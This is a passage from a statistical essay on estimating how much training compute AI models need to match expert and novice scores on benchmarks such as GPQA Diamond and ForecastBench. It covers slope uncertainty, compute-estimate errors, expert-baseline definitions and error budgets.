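Much of the first fit's slope comes from models below 10^24 FLOP. Several of these scored well below the floor, including Yi-1.5-34B at 6 percent, largely because of the formatting problems described earlier. Without the models below 10^24 FLOP, the slope falls to 3.9 points, which isn't significantly different from zero, so a 95 percent Fieller interval for the crossing would have no upper limit. The slope more than doubles from there if two efficient DeepSeek models are also left out, which scored 42 and 43 percent with only slightly more than 10^24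 FLOP.

Epoch AI's figure of 12 is based on newer data and is better evidence than any of these three. An analyst who uses it should still allow for a substantial standard error and check how the answer changes without one developer's models or without the weakest models.

The same table allows a comparison with slopes inside a single model family.

| Models compared | Distance in compute (orders of magnitude) | Slope on GPQA Diamond | Slope on MATH Level 5 |
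|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B and 27B | 0.69 | 4 | 7 |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 1.04 | 8 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B and 405B | 0.68 | 9 | 9 |

*Slopes within families, in accuracy points per order of magnitude, calculated from Epoch AI's older table.*

All six slopes are below Epoch AI's figures of 12 and 17. Each depends on just two scores, and a 3-point error in either would change the slope by about 3 to 4 points, so any single comparison is weak evidence. But if newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, slopes within families should be lower, because the slope from a regression across all models would include part of the benefit of better methods.

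### Differences between model families

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* examines this problem with 77 models from 21 families. The researchers first combined scores from several benchmarks into a few general measures of capability. The most important measure alone accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in scores. Within a family, it rises in a nearly straight line with log compute:

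capability = θ × log compute + ν

Log compute explains more than 90 percent of the variation in capability within each model family the researchers plotted. But each family has its own slope θ and intercept ν, partly because developers train on different material. Some families specialize in code, for example, and others learn largely from synthetic text. Accuracy on a given test is an S-shaped function of capability.

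Pooling model families can distort the estimated slope of a benchmark curve. In an invented example, an older family scores 30 percent at 10^23 FLOP and 38 percent at 10^24, while a newer one scores 50 percent at 10^24.5 FLOP and 58 percent at 10^25.5. Both families gain 8 points per order of magnitude of compute, but a single line fitted to all four models has a slope of 11.7 points. If the newer family had used less compute than the older one, as some efficient recent models have, the pooled slope would have been below 8 or even negative.

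Fitting each family separately avoids this bias, but the paper notes that most families contain only three to five models, too few for reliable extrapolation. A multilevel regression is a reasonable compromise. It fits a separate line for each family but assumes that the lines resemble one another, so data from other families help estimate the lines for small ones. It produces a separate crossing for each family and an estimate of how much crossings vary between families.

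### Average curves and upper boundaries

An analyst also has to choose whether to fit a curve through the middle of the data or near the top. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted theirs near the top in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They collected about 5,000 existing results and tested more than 2,000 further models, nearly all of them adapted from open-weight base models. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a sigmoid meant to lie above 98 percent of models at each level of compute. To do this, their method penalizes the curve 49 times as heavily for being a point below a model's score as for being a point above it.

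They did not simply use the best model at each level of compute, because the best score tends to rise with the number of models tested. A single suspicious result can also distort it. One model adapted from the small Llama-3.2-1B scored 48 percent on MATH Level 5, while the next best model with the same base scored 8 percent.

On the boundary curve, attainable accuracy at 10^24 FLOP is 42.4 percent on GPQA and 53.9 percent on MATH Level 5. Qwen1.5-72B, a more ordinary model trained with slightly more compute, scored 29 percent on GPQA Diamond and 19 percent on MATH Level 5 in Epoch AI's table. The two projects didn't use identical questions and scoring, so these gaps are only a rough guide, but the upper boundary is clearly well above the average in this compute range.

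A higher curve crosses the human line at lower compute. Suppose that models scatter about their average with a standard deviation of 7 points and that both curves gain 12 points per order of magnitude of compute. In a normal distribution, the 98th percentile is 2.05 standard deviations above the mean, or 14.4 points here. The boundary then reaches any human score with 1.2 orders of magnitude less compute than the average does, a factor of 16. The standard error of the human score doesn't include this difference, because the average curve shows the compute at which a typical model matches the human group, while the boundary shows how much compute is enough when developers use it well.

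Near a floor or ceiling, the average and boundary curves are no longer parallel, so the gap in compute between the points where they reach a human score depends on that score. The boundary curve can also reach a human score that the average curve never reaches. Analysts who compare novices with experts should therefore use the same kind of curve for both.

The large number of models makes the boundary look more precise than it is. Many are adaptations of the same base model and share its training compute. In one three-month period, the data included 197 adaptations of Llama-3-8B. Only 26 base models appear at least ten times in any one period, so the evidence on slope comes from a few dozen levels of compute at most. A bootstrap should therefore resample base models instead of individual adaptations.

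Zhang and colleagues checked whether boundaries fitted to one period held for the next. On GPQA and three other benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. On MATH Level 5, the boundary kept moving up. When they fitted boundaries to data on leading models, including closed ones, they found a clear gain from compute on GPQA Diamond but none on MATH Level 5. This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's 17 points. The likely explanation is that the best small models already do very well on MATH Level 5, so the boundary has little room to rise, but many other models score far lower, so the average can still rise.

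### Errors in compute estimates flatten the slope

All of these fits depend on compute figures that may be wrong. Even for models with public details, different methods can give different figures. Epoch AI gets 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Llama 3-70B by counting operations and 9.8 × 10^24 from chip time, and uses a value in between. For Zhipu AI's GLM-4, it relies on a speculative figure of 200 billion parameters. It estimates Mistral Large's compute from a reported training cost of less than 20 million euros. For GPT-4, its 90 percent interval runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

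Random errors of this kind do more than add noise. Among the models with the highest estimated compute, some are there because their compute was overestimated. Their accuracy reflects their lower true compute, which pulls down the right end of the fitted line. At the left end, underestimated models pull the line up. The fitted line is therefore too flat. If the errors are independent of true compute and of the scatter in accuracy, the average result in a large sample is

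fitted slope = true slope × σ² / (σ² + τ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of true log compute among the models and τ is the standard deviation of the errors. With a true spread of 1 order of magnitude and an error of 0.5, the fraction is 1/1.25, or 0.8, so a true slope of 12 becomes 9.6.

Epoch AI's general error ranges for compute estimates, given earlier, can be converted into standard deviations by assuming normally distributed errors in log compute.

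| Confidence label and 90 percent range | Standard deviation of the error (orders of magnitude) | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| "Confident", within a factor of 3 | 0.29 | 11.1 |
| "Likely", within a factor of 10 | 0.61 | 8.8 |
| "Speculative", within a factor of 31 | 0.91 | 6.6 |

*Illustration: the slope an analyst would find if the true slope were 12 points and the true spread of compute 1 order of magnitude.*

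Errors in compute estimates flatten the fitted curve more when the models cover a narrow range of compute. For the 14 models with at least 10^24 FLOP in the earlier table, the standard deviation of estimated log compute is only 0.5. If every estimate had the error of the "confident" class, errors would account for about a third of the observed variance, and the fitted slope would be about a third too low.

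The flattened line still passes through the models' average compute and average accuracy, so it crosses the human score farther from average compute. In the earlier illustration, the human score is 20 points above average accuracy. Flattening the slope from 12 to 9.6 points per order of magnitude moves the crossing from 1.67 to 2.08 orders of magnitude above average compute, which overestimates the compute by a factor of 2.6. If the human score were below average accuracy, flattening would instead underestimate the compute.

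An analyst who knows the size of the errors can correct the slope by dividing it by the fraction, here 0.8, though this also increases its standard error. If the estimates are best guesses, so that the true values for models given the same estimate average out to that estimate, the errors don't flatten a straight-line regression and the correction is inappropriate. If every estimate is twice the true value, the slope is unaffected, but the crossing compute is also twice as high as it should be.

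### Why a crossing needs a date

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same score with less compute, which moves the benchmark curve to the left. Denain notes that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 outperform older ones with the same training compute. In Epoch AI's table, Llama 3-70B, released in April 2024, scored 22 percent on MATH Level 5. Qwen2.5-72B, released that September with almost exactly the same estimated compute, scored 58 percent. At 17 points per order of magnitude of compute, that 36-point gain is equivalent to 2.1 orders of magnitude, or about 130 times as much compute. Comparing two models can't establish a general rate of progress, and a developer can concentrate on mathematics, but the gain shows how quickly an estimate of the compute needed to reach human scores on this benchmark can become out of date.

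Progress on GPQA looks slower. Meta released Llama 3.1-70B three months after Llama 3-70B, and Epoch AI lists the same compute for both. The score rose from 38 to 45 percent, which equals the gain expected from about 0.6 orders of magnitude more compute at a slope of 12 percentage points per order of magnitude.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they estimated the upper boundary of scores for models with 13 billion parameters. Between the earliest and latest dates in their data, it rose from 3 to 94 percent on MATH Level 5, but only from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge. Models of the same size can use different amounts of training compute, and some of the gain may have come from training small models on more data. Even so, no single rate of progress seems to fit every benchmark.

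If the curve moves left by g orders of magnitude a year without changing shape, the crossing at time t is

x*(t) = x*(t₀) − g × (t − t₀)

where t₀ is the date to which the original estimate applies. With an invented rate of half an order a year, a crossing at 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024 would fall to 10^24 by mid-2026. At a slope of 12, a 6-point error in the human score would move the crossing by as much as one year of this progress. A crossing compute without a date can therefore mislead readers even if the human score is perfect.

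Analysts can include release date as a second predictor in the regression, so that the slope for compute describes models made at about the same time. If compute and date are very strongly correlated, the data can't separate their effects well. Including small recent models and large older ones in the sample helps. Even then, it can be wrong to assume that a later release date shifts the curve by the same amount at every level of compute. On MATH Level 5, Zhang and colleagues found that newly tested models raised the boundary mainly at high compute, so the curve became steeper as well as higher.

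### Inference compute and undisclosed training compute

Scores also depend on inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. OpenAI's o1-preview, which generates a long chain of reasoning before answering, scored 70 percent on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's table, compared with 49 percent for GPT-4o. At 12 points per order of magnitude, that 21-point gap equals the effect of a 56-fold increase in training compute. Inference compute may not account for the whole gap, because OpenAI also trained o1-preview differently. But if the models in a fit use very different amounts of computation per answer, training compute alone can't explain their scores. An analyst can hold constant the number of tokens and attempts allowed for each question, or fit separate curves for models that reason at length and models that don't.

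Missing compute data are harder to deal with. The table has no training compute for any of its Claude or Gemini models, and among OpenAI's models only GPT-4 has an estimate. The five highest scores on GPQA Diamond, from 56 to 70 percent, all belong to models without compute estimates. Leaving out high scorers tends to flatten the fitted slope if those models also used a lot of compute. The highest score from a model with an estimate is 51 percent, by Llama 3.1-405B, so estimating the compute needed to match any higher human score means extrapolating the fitted curve.

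## A worked error budget for GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond suits a worked example because Epoch AI has published many models' scores on it alongside their training compute, and because at least three different expert scores are in use. This section estimates the compute at which models like those in Epoch AI's older table would match experts, and identifies which errors matter most. Where an input has no published value, the calculation uses a labelled assumption.

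### The test and its expert scores

GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its four-option questions to be hard to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a full benchmark of 448 questions and a Diamond subset of the 198 hardest.

| Expert score (percent) | Who answered | Which questions |
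|---|---|---|
| 65 | People with a PhD in the field, or working toward one | The full benchmark |
| 70 | PhD holders recruited by OpenAI | Diamond |
| 81 | The experts who checked the questions during development | Diamond |

*Expert scores in common use for GPQA.*

The 65 percent figure often appears next to Diamond results, although it describes the full benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, for instance, says that PhD experts score 65 percent on the 198 Diamond questions. The full benchmark also contains questions left out of Diamond, some of them flawed. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, the experts' score rises to 74 percent when adjusted for problems they identified afterwards.

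The 70 percent figure comes from OpenAI. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 beat experts with PhDs whom the company had recruited to answer Diamond questions. It gives o1's score, 77.3 percent, but not the experts' score, how many there were or how much time they had. A press report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* puts the experts at just under 70 percent. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) cites an "expert baseline of 70%" for GPQA, without mentioning Diamond.

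It is also unclear whether OpenAI's experts answered only questions in their own fields. In the blog post *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026), a chemist gives their exact score as 69.7 percent and suspects that they answered questions outside their fields too. If a third of each person's questions were in their own field and they got all of those right, they would have scored about 55 percent on the rest. The chemist also expects that three experts working together, one from each field, would get everything right. That would be another human baseline, which a benchmark curve with a ceiling below 100 percent would never reach.

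### How choosing the questions raises the expert score

The 81 percent figure has a different problem, because the experts' answers helped decide which questions entered the Diamond set. According to *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, the set contains questions that the expert validators answered correctly but no more than one of three non-experts did.

Choosing questions this way raises the expert score for two reasons. It removes questions that are flawed or unusually hard for experts, which makes the test easier for any expert. It also favors questions that these particular experts answered correctly by luck, and other experts would not share that luck.

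A hypothetical example separates the two effects. Suppose experts have an 85 percent chance of correctly answering each question in one half of a set and a 45 percent chance in the other half, for an average of 65 percent. Two experts try each question, and the developers keep the ones that both get right. On average, they keep 72 percent of the easier questions and 20 percent of the harder ones, so easier questions make up 78 percent of the final set. New experts would average 76 percent on this set, while the original two necessarily scored 100 percent. Of the 35-point rise from 65 to 100, 11 points come from the final set being easier and 24 from the original experts' luck.

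The actual rule must have been less strict, because otherwise the experts would have scored 100 percent on Diamond instead of 81 percent. If two experts checked each question and at least one was always right, about 75 of the 198 questions were included even though one expert answered incorrectly. Some were probably included because that expert later accepted having made a mistake.

A human baseline for Diamond should include the real part of the rise but not the part due to luck, because models answer the same selected questions. The 81 percent is therefore probably too high for new experts, while the 65 percent is probably too low because it includes questions that the developers later dropped. OpenAI's experts did not help choose the questions, so their 70 percent does not have this bias. But it could be too low for specialists if OpenAI's experts had to answer questions outside their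 fields.

These differences greatly change the estimated compute at the crossing. At Epoch AI's slope of about 12 accuracy points per order of magnitude, going from 70 to 81.2 percent takes a little under one order of magnitude more compute, or about nine times as much. Going from 65 to 81.2 percent takes 1.35 orders of magnitude more, or 22 times as much.

Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. If 198 independent answers average 70 percent, the standard error is 3.3 points and the 95 percent interval extends 6.4 points each way. At 12 points per order of magnitude, that is 0.53 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 3.4, in each direction. The true error is larger if a few people gave most of the answers. If ten experts each answered about 20 questions and their abilities differ with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is 5.7 points and the interval extends 0.92 orders of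 magnitude each way.

### The models behind the curve

The next table lists the models in Epoch AI's data trained with at least 10^24 FLOP. The last column compares each model with a line of slope 12 through the models' average.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Accuracy (percent) | Standard error | Points above or below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 42 | 2.0 | +13 |
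| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 43 | 1.6 | +12 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1.3 × 10^24 | 29 | 4.3 | −2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 × 10^24 | 35 | 1.7 | +2 |
| DBRX | 2.6 × 10^24 | 30 | 3.7 | −4 |
| Qwen2-72B | 3.0 × 10^24 | 38 | 2.5 | +3 |
| Hermes 2 Theta (Llama 3-70B) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 37 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Llama 3-70B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 38 | 3.7 | −2 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 45 | 2.3 | +5 |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | 34 | 2.0 | −8 |
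| GLM-4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 36 | 2.7 | −6 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | 42 | 2.4 | −2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 33 | 3.3 | −12 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51 | 3.1 | +3 |

*Compute, accuracy and standard error from Epoch AI's older table. The last column is calculated from them.*

The 14 models average 38.1 percent, and their log compute averages 24.74, or 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Their scores scatter about the line with a standard deviation of 7.0 points. Errors in measuring the models' accuracy account for about 15 percent of that variance, so most of the scatter reflects real differences between models or errors in their compute estimates.

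With x again standing for log compute, the line reaches a human score h at

x* = 24.74 + (h − 38.1) / 12

For OpenAI's human baseline of 70 percent, this gives a log10 compute of 27.40, or about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is 66 times the compute of Llama 3.1-405B, the largest model in the table, so the estimate is a long extrapolation.

It also relies heavily on Epoch AI's slope of 12 points. As the previous section showed, fitting these 14 models alone gives a slope of only 3.9 points, with a standard error of 3.3. Extending that line to 70 percent would put the crossing near 10^33 FLOP. Epoch AI's slope is better supported, but it fits these models rather poorly.

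The table has no compute estimates for any Claude or Gemini model, or for any OpenAI model except GPT-4. This excludes o1-preview, which scored 70 percent and is the only model in the table level with OpenAI's experts. An analyst therefore has to leave out the models that would do most to locate the crossing. A later Epoch AI table covers the range where scores are needed, with seven newer models at 67 to 87 percent, but it doesn't list training compute.

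### Simulating the crossing

A simulation combines all the errors by repeating the estimate many times with different inputs. For the 70 percent baseline, it could work as follows:

1. Draw a human score from a normal distribution with mean 70 and standard error 3.3.
2. Draw a benchmark line. Its height at average compute has mean 38.1 and standard error 1.9 (the scatter of 7.0 divided by the square root of 14). Its slope has mean 12 and an assumed standard error of 3.
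3. Draw an error shared by all the compute estimates, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.15 orders of magnitude, and move the line sideways by that amount.
4. Solve for the compute at which the line reaches the human score. If the slope is zero or negative, record that there is no crossing.
5. Repeat 10,000 times and sort the results. The middle one is the central estimate, and the middle 95 percent form the interval.

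Epoch AI gives no standard error for its slope, so this budget assumes a value of 3, slightly below the 3.2 to 3.4 from the regressions on its older table. The shared compute error represents mistakes that affect most models alike, such as a consistent overestimate of how efficiently developers use their chips. For comparison, Epoch AI's two methods of estimating Llama 3-70B's compute differ by 0.19 orders of magnitude. Step 3 leaves out errors that affect only one model because they already contribute to the scatter about the line and would be counted twice.

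The standard error of 1.9 is probably somewhat too small because it was calculated as if the 14 models were independent. Four of them are Llama 3 models or adaptations of one, and the two DeepSeek models are closely related. An analyst with a larger table could replace step 2 by resampling whole model families and fitting an S-shaped curve to each resample.

The intervals below come from Fieller's method, which for a straight line gives practically the same result without random draws.

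### The error budget for one expert score

An error budget lists how much each source of error adds to the variance of the crossing. The next table shows these contributions for the 70 percent baseline, calculated with the delta method.

| Source of error | Standard error of the input | Effect on the crossing (orders of magnitude) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the line | 3 points per order (assumed) | 0.67 | 79% |
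| Sampling of human answers | 3.3 points (assumes 198 independent answers) | 0.27 | 13% |
| Height of the line at average compute | 1.9 points | 0.16 | 4% |
| Error shared by compute estimates | 0.15 orders (assumed) | 0.15 | 4% |
| Total | | 0.75 | 100% |

*Error budget for a human baseline of 70 percent and a straight line with a slope of 12.*

Uncertainty in the slope accounts for most of the variance because the human score is far above the models' average. The crossing is 2.66 orders of magnitude from average compute, and the effect of a slope error grows with that distance. Using the ten-expert example instead of 198 independent answers would raise the human baseline's share of the variance from 13 to 31 percent, but the slope would still account for most of it.

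Fieller's method gives a 95 percent interval from about 2 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^30 FLOP. The upper limit is over 500 times the central estimate of 2.5 × 10^27, while the lower limit is about one-eleventh of it. Including only human sampling error would give a range from 7 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^27, which is far narrower than the data justify.

The budget also assumes that the curve is a straight line. Two S-shaped curves can illustrate how much this matters. Both pass through the same average point, with a floor of 25 percent and an assumed ceiling of 97 percent. One has a slope of 12 at the models' average score and becomes steeper above it. The other has its steepest slope, 12, at 61 percent, halfway between the floor and the ceiling.

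| Curve | Crossing at 65 percent | Crossing at 70 percent | Crossing at 81 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, slope 12 at the models' average | 1.9 × 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Straight line, slope 12 | 9.6 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.1 × 10^28 |
| S-curve, steepest slope 12 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 5.8 × 10^27 | 7.9 × 10^28 |

*Crossing compute in FLOP for three curves through the same average point.*

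All three curves could be described as rising "about 12 points per tenfold increase" in compute, yet their crossings at 70 percent differ by a factor of 17. At the compute of Llama 3.1-405B, they predict 51, 48 and 45 percent, in the order of the table. The model scored 51 percent, but individual models scatter by 7 points, so this is weak evidence for the steeper curve.

### The budget across expert definitions

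Repeating the calculation for all three expert scores shows how the definition affects the result. Each row assumes 198 independent human answers and the straight line.

| Human baseline (percent) | Central crossing (FLOP) | 95 percent interval (FLOP) | Share of variance from human sampling | Share from the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 1 × 10^27 | 1 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^29 | 18% | 71% |
| 70 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^26 to 1 × 10^30 | 13% | 79% |
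| 81 | 2 × 10^28 | 1 × 10^27 to 8 × 10^31 | 6% | 89% |

*Results for each expert score, with the same assumptions as the error budget.*

The choice of expert score matters even though the intervals overlap almost entirely. All three crossings depend on the same line, so an error in its height or in the compute estimates moves them together. The ratio between the crossings at 65 and 81 percent depends only on the slope. The ratio is 63 at a slope of 9, 22 at a slope of 12, and 12 at a slope of 15. Choosing the wrong baseline therefore makes the estimate wrong by a large factor under any plausible slope.

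An analyst should choose one target group rather than average the three crossings. The group could be, for example, specialists who see the Diamond questions for the first time and answer only in their own fields. No published score measures exactly that group. If its true score is equally likely to be anywhere between 70 and 81 percent, the standard deviation is 3.2 points, almost the same as the sampling error from 198 answers. More answers under OpenAI's conditions would not reduce this uncertainty, so a small study of the target group could help more than a large study of a poorly defined one.

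The benchmark's total score also hides differences between subjects. In OpenAI's tests, o1 scored 93 percent in physics, 69 in biology and 65 in chemistry. OpenAI published no expert scores by subject. If its experts scored 70 percent in each, o1 would have beaten the physicists by 23 points but trailed the biologists by 1 and the chemists by 5. Separate curves and baselines for each subject would give three crossings, but each would be based on far fewer questions.

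### How many human answers are enough

Suppose an analyst wants human sampling to add no more than plus or minus 0.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of two, to the 95 percent interval for the crossing. At a slope of 12 points, the interval for the human score can then extend at most 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 points each way. Setting 1.96 binomial standard errors equal to that limit and solving for the number of independent answers gives

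N = p(1 − p) × [1.96 / (0.3 × slope)]²

where p and the slope are written as fractions, so 12 points is 0.12.

| Human score (percent) | Slope at that score | Independent answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 | 710 |
| 70 | 12 | 620 |
| 70 | 6 | 2,490 |
| 90 | 3.2 | 3,750 |

*Answers needed for human sampling alone to give plus or minus 0.3 orders of magnitude.*

The last row uses the slope that the earlier illustration gave at 90 percent, near a ceiling of 95. A single answer there has less than half the variance of an answer at 70 percent, yet the study needs six times as many because the curve is so shallow. (The formula is also less accurate near a ceiling, where the interval is lopsided.)

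A study needs more than 620 answers if each expert answers several questions. If experts' abilities have a standard deviation of 15 points and each expert answers 20 questions, the study needs about 1,890 answers from 95 experts. Asking each expert only five questions lowers the total to about 890 answers but requires 178 experts.

For the Diamond estimate above, even unlimited human testing would lower the standard error of the crossing only from 0.75 to 0.70 orders of magnitude. Halving the standard error of the slope would lower the crossing's standard error to 0.48. Developers could help reduce the slope's standard error at no cost by publishing the training compute of models that score around 70 percent.

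Human testing becomes much more valuable once the fit includes models that score near the human baseline. If an analyst had 14 models with known compute that averaged 70 percent, with the same scatter as before, the crossing would be at their average compute, so an error in the slope would hardly matter. The standard error would fall to 0.35 orders of magnitude, and human sampling would account for 61 percent of the variance. Increasing the number of independent human answers from 198 to 620 would then narrow the 95 percent interval from ±0.68 to ±0.52 orders of magnitude.

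Researchers who can choose the benchmark should also consider its slope near the human score, because doubling that slope reduces the effect of human sampling error as much as quadrupling the number of answers. Money is therefore better spent on a steeper benchmark when experts score close to the ceiling. If experts already score in the steep middle part of the curve and the models in the fit reach that level, more human testing is the better use of it.

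### Knowing that models passed experts, and knowing where

Current models score far above all three expert scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 percent in Artificial Analysis' tests, 15 points above the highest expert score. With 198 independent human answers, the 95 percent interval around that expert score reaches only 87 percent, and the standard error of the model's score is about 1.3 points. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated".

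That conclusion depends only on which score is higher, so a 5-point error in the human baseline doesn't affect it when the scores are 15 or 25 points apart. But the crossing compute depends on the exact human score, and at a slope of 12, the same error changes it by a factor of 2.6.

Uncertainty about the baseline still matters for models that score close to it. Of the 138 entries on Vals AI's list, 66 score above 81 percent and another 29 score between 70 and 81, so whether those 29 match experts depends on how the expert baseline is defined. For some models, measurement error alone can change the answer. Meta reported 69.8 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, just above the 69.7 percent attributed to OpenAI's experts, while Epoch AI measured 67.0 percent with a standard error of 2.8 points.

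The date of the crossing is also fairly well known. OpenAI's models passed 70 percent in September 2024, when the company reported 73 percent for o1-preview and 77 percent for o1. They passed 81 percent in spring 2025 with o3, which scored 84 percent in Vals AI's test. Raising the baseline from 70 to 81 percent delays the crossing by less than a year but multiplies the crossing compute by about nine. Dates are easier to establish than compute because companies announce their releases, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used for any of these three models.

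More high scores from models with undisclosed compute will not narrow the estimate much, but they show that today's developers have enough compute to reach expert scores. That makes the upper end of the calculated interval, 1.3 × 10^30 operations, implausible for current methods. A million of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 30 percent of peak speed would need about 140 years to perform that many operations. But the interval describes the trend among models from 2023 and 2024. More efficient newer models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which scored 71.7 percent in Epoch AI's tests, could have outscored the experts with much less compute.

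## Error bars on the compute distance from novice to expert

The expert and novice crossings are the amounts of compute at which AI systems match experts and novices. The distance W is the expert crossing minus the novice crossing, both in log10 compute, so if W = 2, AI systems need 100 times as much compute to match experts as to match novices. Some errors cancel in the subtraction, but others grow with the distance.

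### The distance on a straight line

On the line accuracy = a + b × x, an expert score h_E has its crossing at (h_E − a)/b and a novice score h_N at (h_N − a)/b. Subtracting gives

W = (h_E − h_N) / b

The intercept a cancels because raising or lowering the whole line moves both crossings equally. Pharmacologists use the same form of expression to compare the strength of two preparations of a drug. Armitage, Bennett and Finney, in *Point and interval estimation in the combination of bioassay results*, divide the difference between the intercepts of two parallel dose-response lines by their common slope. In the benchmark problem, the difference between two target scores is divided by the slope of a single line.

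If the errors in the two human scores are independent, the delta method gives

Var(W) ≈ [Var(h_E) + Var(h_N)] / b² + W² × Var(b) / b²

In an invented example, novices score 35 percent and experts 65 percent, each with a standard error of 3 points, and AI scores rise by 12 points per order of magnitude of training compute, also with a standard error of 3 points. The compute distance W is then 30/12 = 2.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 320. The human scores contribute 18/144 = 0.125 to the variance of W, and the slope contributes 2.5² × 9/144 = 0.39. The standard error of W is therefore 0.72 orders of magnitude, and the slope accounts for 76 percent of the variance.

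Dividing the formula by W² shows that the squared relative error of W is the sum of the squared relative errors of the gap and the slope. The gap of 30 points has a standard error of 4.2, or 14 percent, and the slope's is 25 percent, which gives 29 percent for W. More human testing helps most when the gap has the larger relative error. In this example the slope does, so even perfect human scores would lower the standard error of W only to 0.63, while halving the slope's error would lower it to 0.47.

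As the error budget showed, an error in the slope hardly matters for a single crossing at the models' average compute, where human sampling can be the main source of error. But slope error always affects W, because two different scores can't both be crossed at that average.

Fieller's method, with the gap in scores as the numerator, gives a 95 percent interval for W of 1.5 to 5.1 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 31 to about 120,000. The delta method gives 1.1 to 3.9 orders. This problem arose early in drug testing, where *On the calculation of the error of biological assays* warns that the approximate formula becomes "grossly inadequate" when the slope is poorly determined.

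### Why two separate error bars mislead

The error bars on the novice and expert crossings can't be combined as if they were independent, because both crossings come from the same line. The next table shows how this affects the example above, with a standard error of 2 points for the models' average accuracy.

| Models' average accuracy (percent) | SE of novice crossing | SE of expert crossing | SE of W if treated as independent | Correct SE of W |
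|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 35 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 0.72 |

*Illustration with invented inputs: standard errors in orders of magnitude, for human scores of 35 and 65 percent.*

The independent calculation understates the error in W when the models' average is between the two human scores, because a slope error then moves the crossings in opposite directions. It overstates the error when both human scores are above the average, because a slope error then moves both crossings the same way. In the last row, the two 95 percent intervals overlap, although the human scores are seven standard errors apart and the order of the crossings is hardly in doubt. Toxicologists have often used non-overlapping intervals to judge whether two lethal doses differ. *Comparing lethal dose ratios using probit regression with arbitrary slopes* notes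 that this test is thought to be conservative, and computes an interval for the ratio of the doses instead.

Other shared errors cancel as well. If every compute estimate is twice the true value, both crossings double and W stays the same. Better algorithms also leave W unchanged if they move the whole curve left without changing its shape. But W is unaffected only if both crossings come from the same curve. An analyst who takes the novice crossing from one curve and the expert crossing from another fitted three years later will underestimate W by 1.5 orders of magnitude, at the earlier hypothetical rate of half an order a year.

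Errors in the slope don't cancel out of W. Random errors in compute estimates flatten the fitted line, and in the earlier example they reduced the slope to 0.8 of its true value. That would increase W from 2.5 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. A pooled slope that includes the benefit of better methods is too steep and makes W too small.

The two human scores can also share an error if both groups answered the same sample of questions, and part of that error then cancels in the gap between the scores, as in the earlier comparison of people with models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) both recommend this paired analysis for comparing two AI models, since it requires no extra data. Pairing helps less with two human groups, because each group also has sampling error from its own members. If the errors in the two averages have a correlation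 of 0.5, the standard error of the 30-point gap falls from 4.2 to 3 points. The standard error of W falls only from 0.72 to 0.67, because most of it comes from uncertainty in the slope.

### Forecasters on ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests how well people and AI systems predict future events. The study recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, to answer the same questions. It measured accuracy by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent gets 0.25. The public scored 0.121 and the superforecasters 0.096.

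Karger and colleagues fitted a line to AI models' scores against the logarithm of training compute. The line reaches the superforecasters' score at 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a bootstrapped 95 percent interval from 9.7 × 10^25 to 8.7 × 10^28. Their slope reproduces this crossing only if the logarithm is natural, which makes the slope 0.028 Brier points per order of magnitude of compute. Dividing the 0.025-point gap between the groups by this slope gives a W of 0.9 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 8.

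The 95 percent intervals for the public (0.101 to 0.141) and the superforecasters (0.076 to 0.116) overlap. If the two groups' errors were independent, the gap between their scores would have a standard error of 0.014. But the gap had a p-value below 0.001 in the paired test, which requires a standard error of at most about 0.008. The groups' errors must therefore have a correlation of at least about 0.7, presumably because questions that surprised one group also surprised the other.

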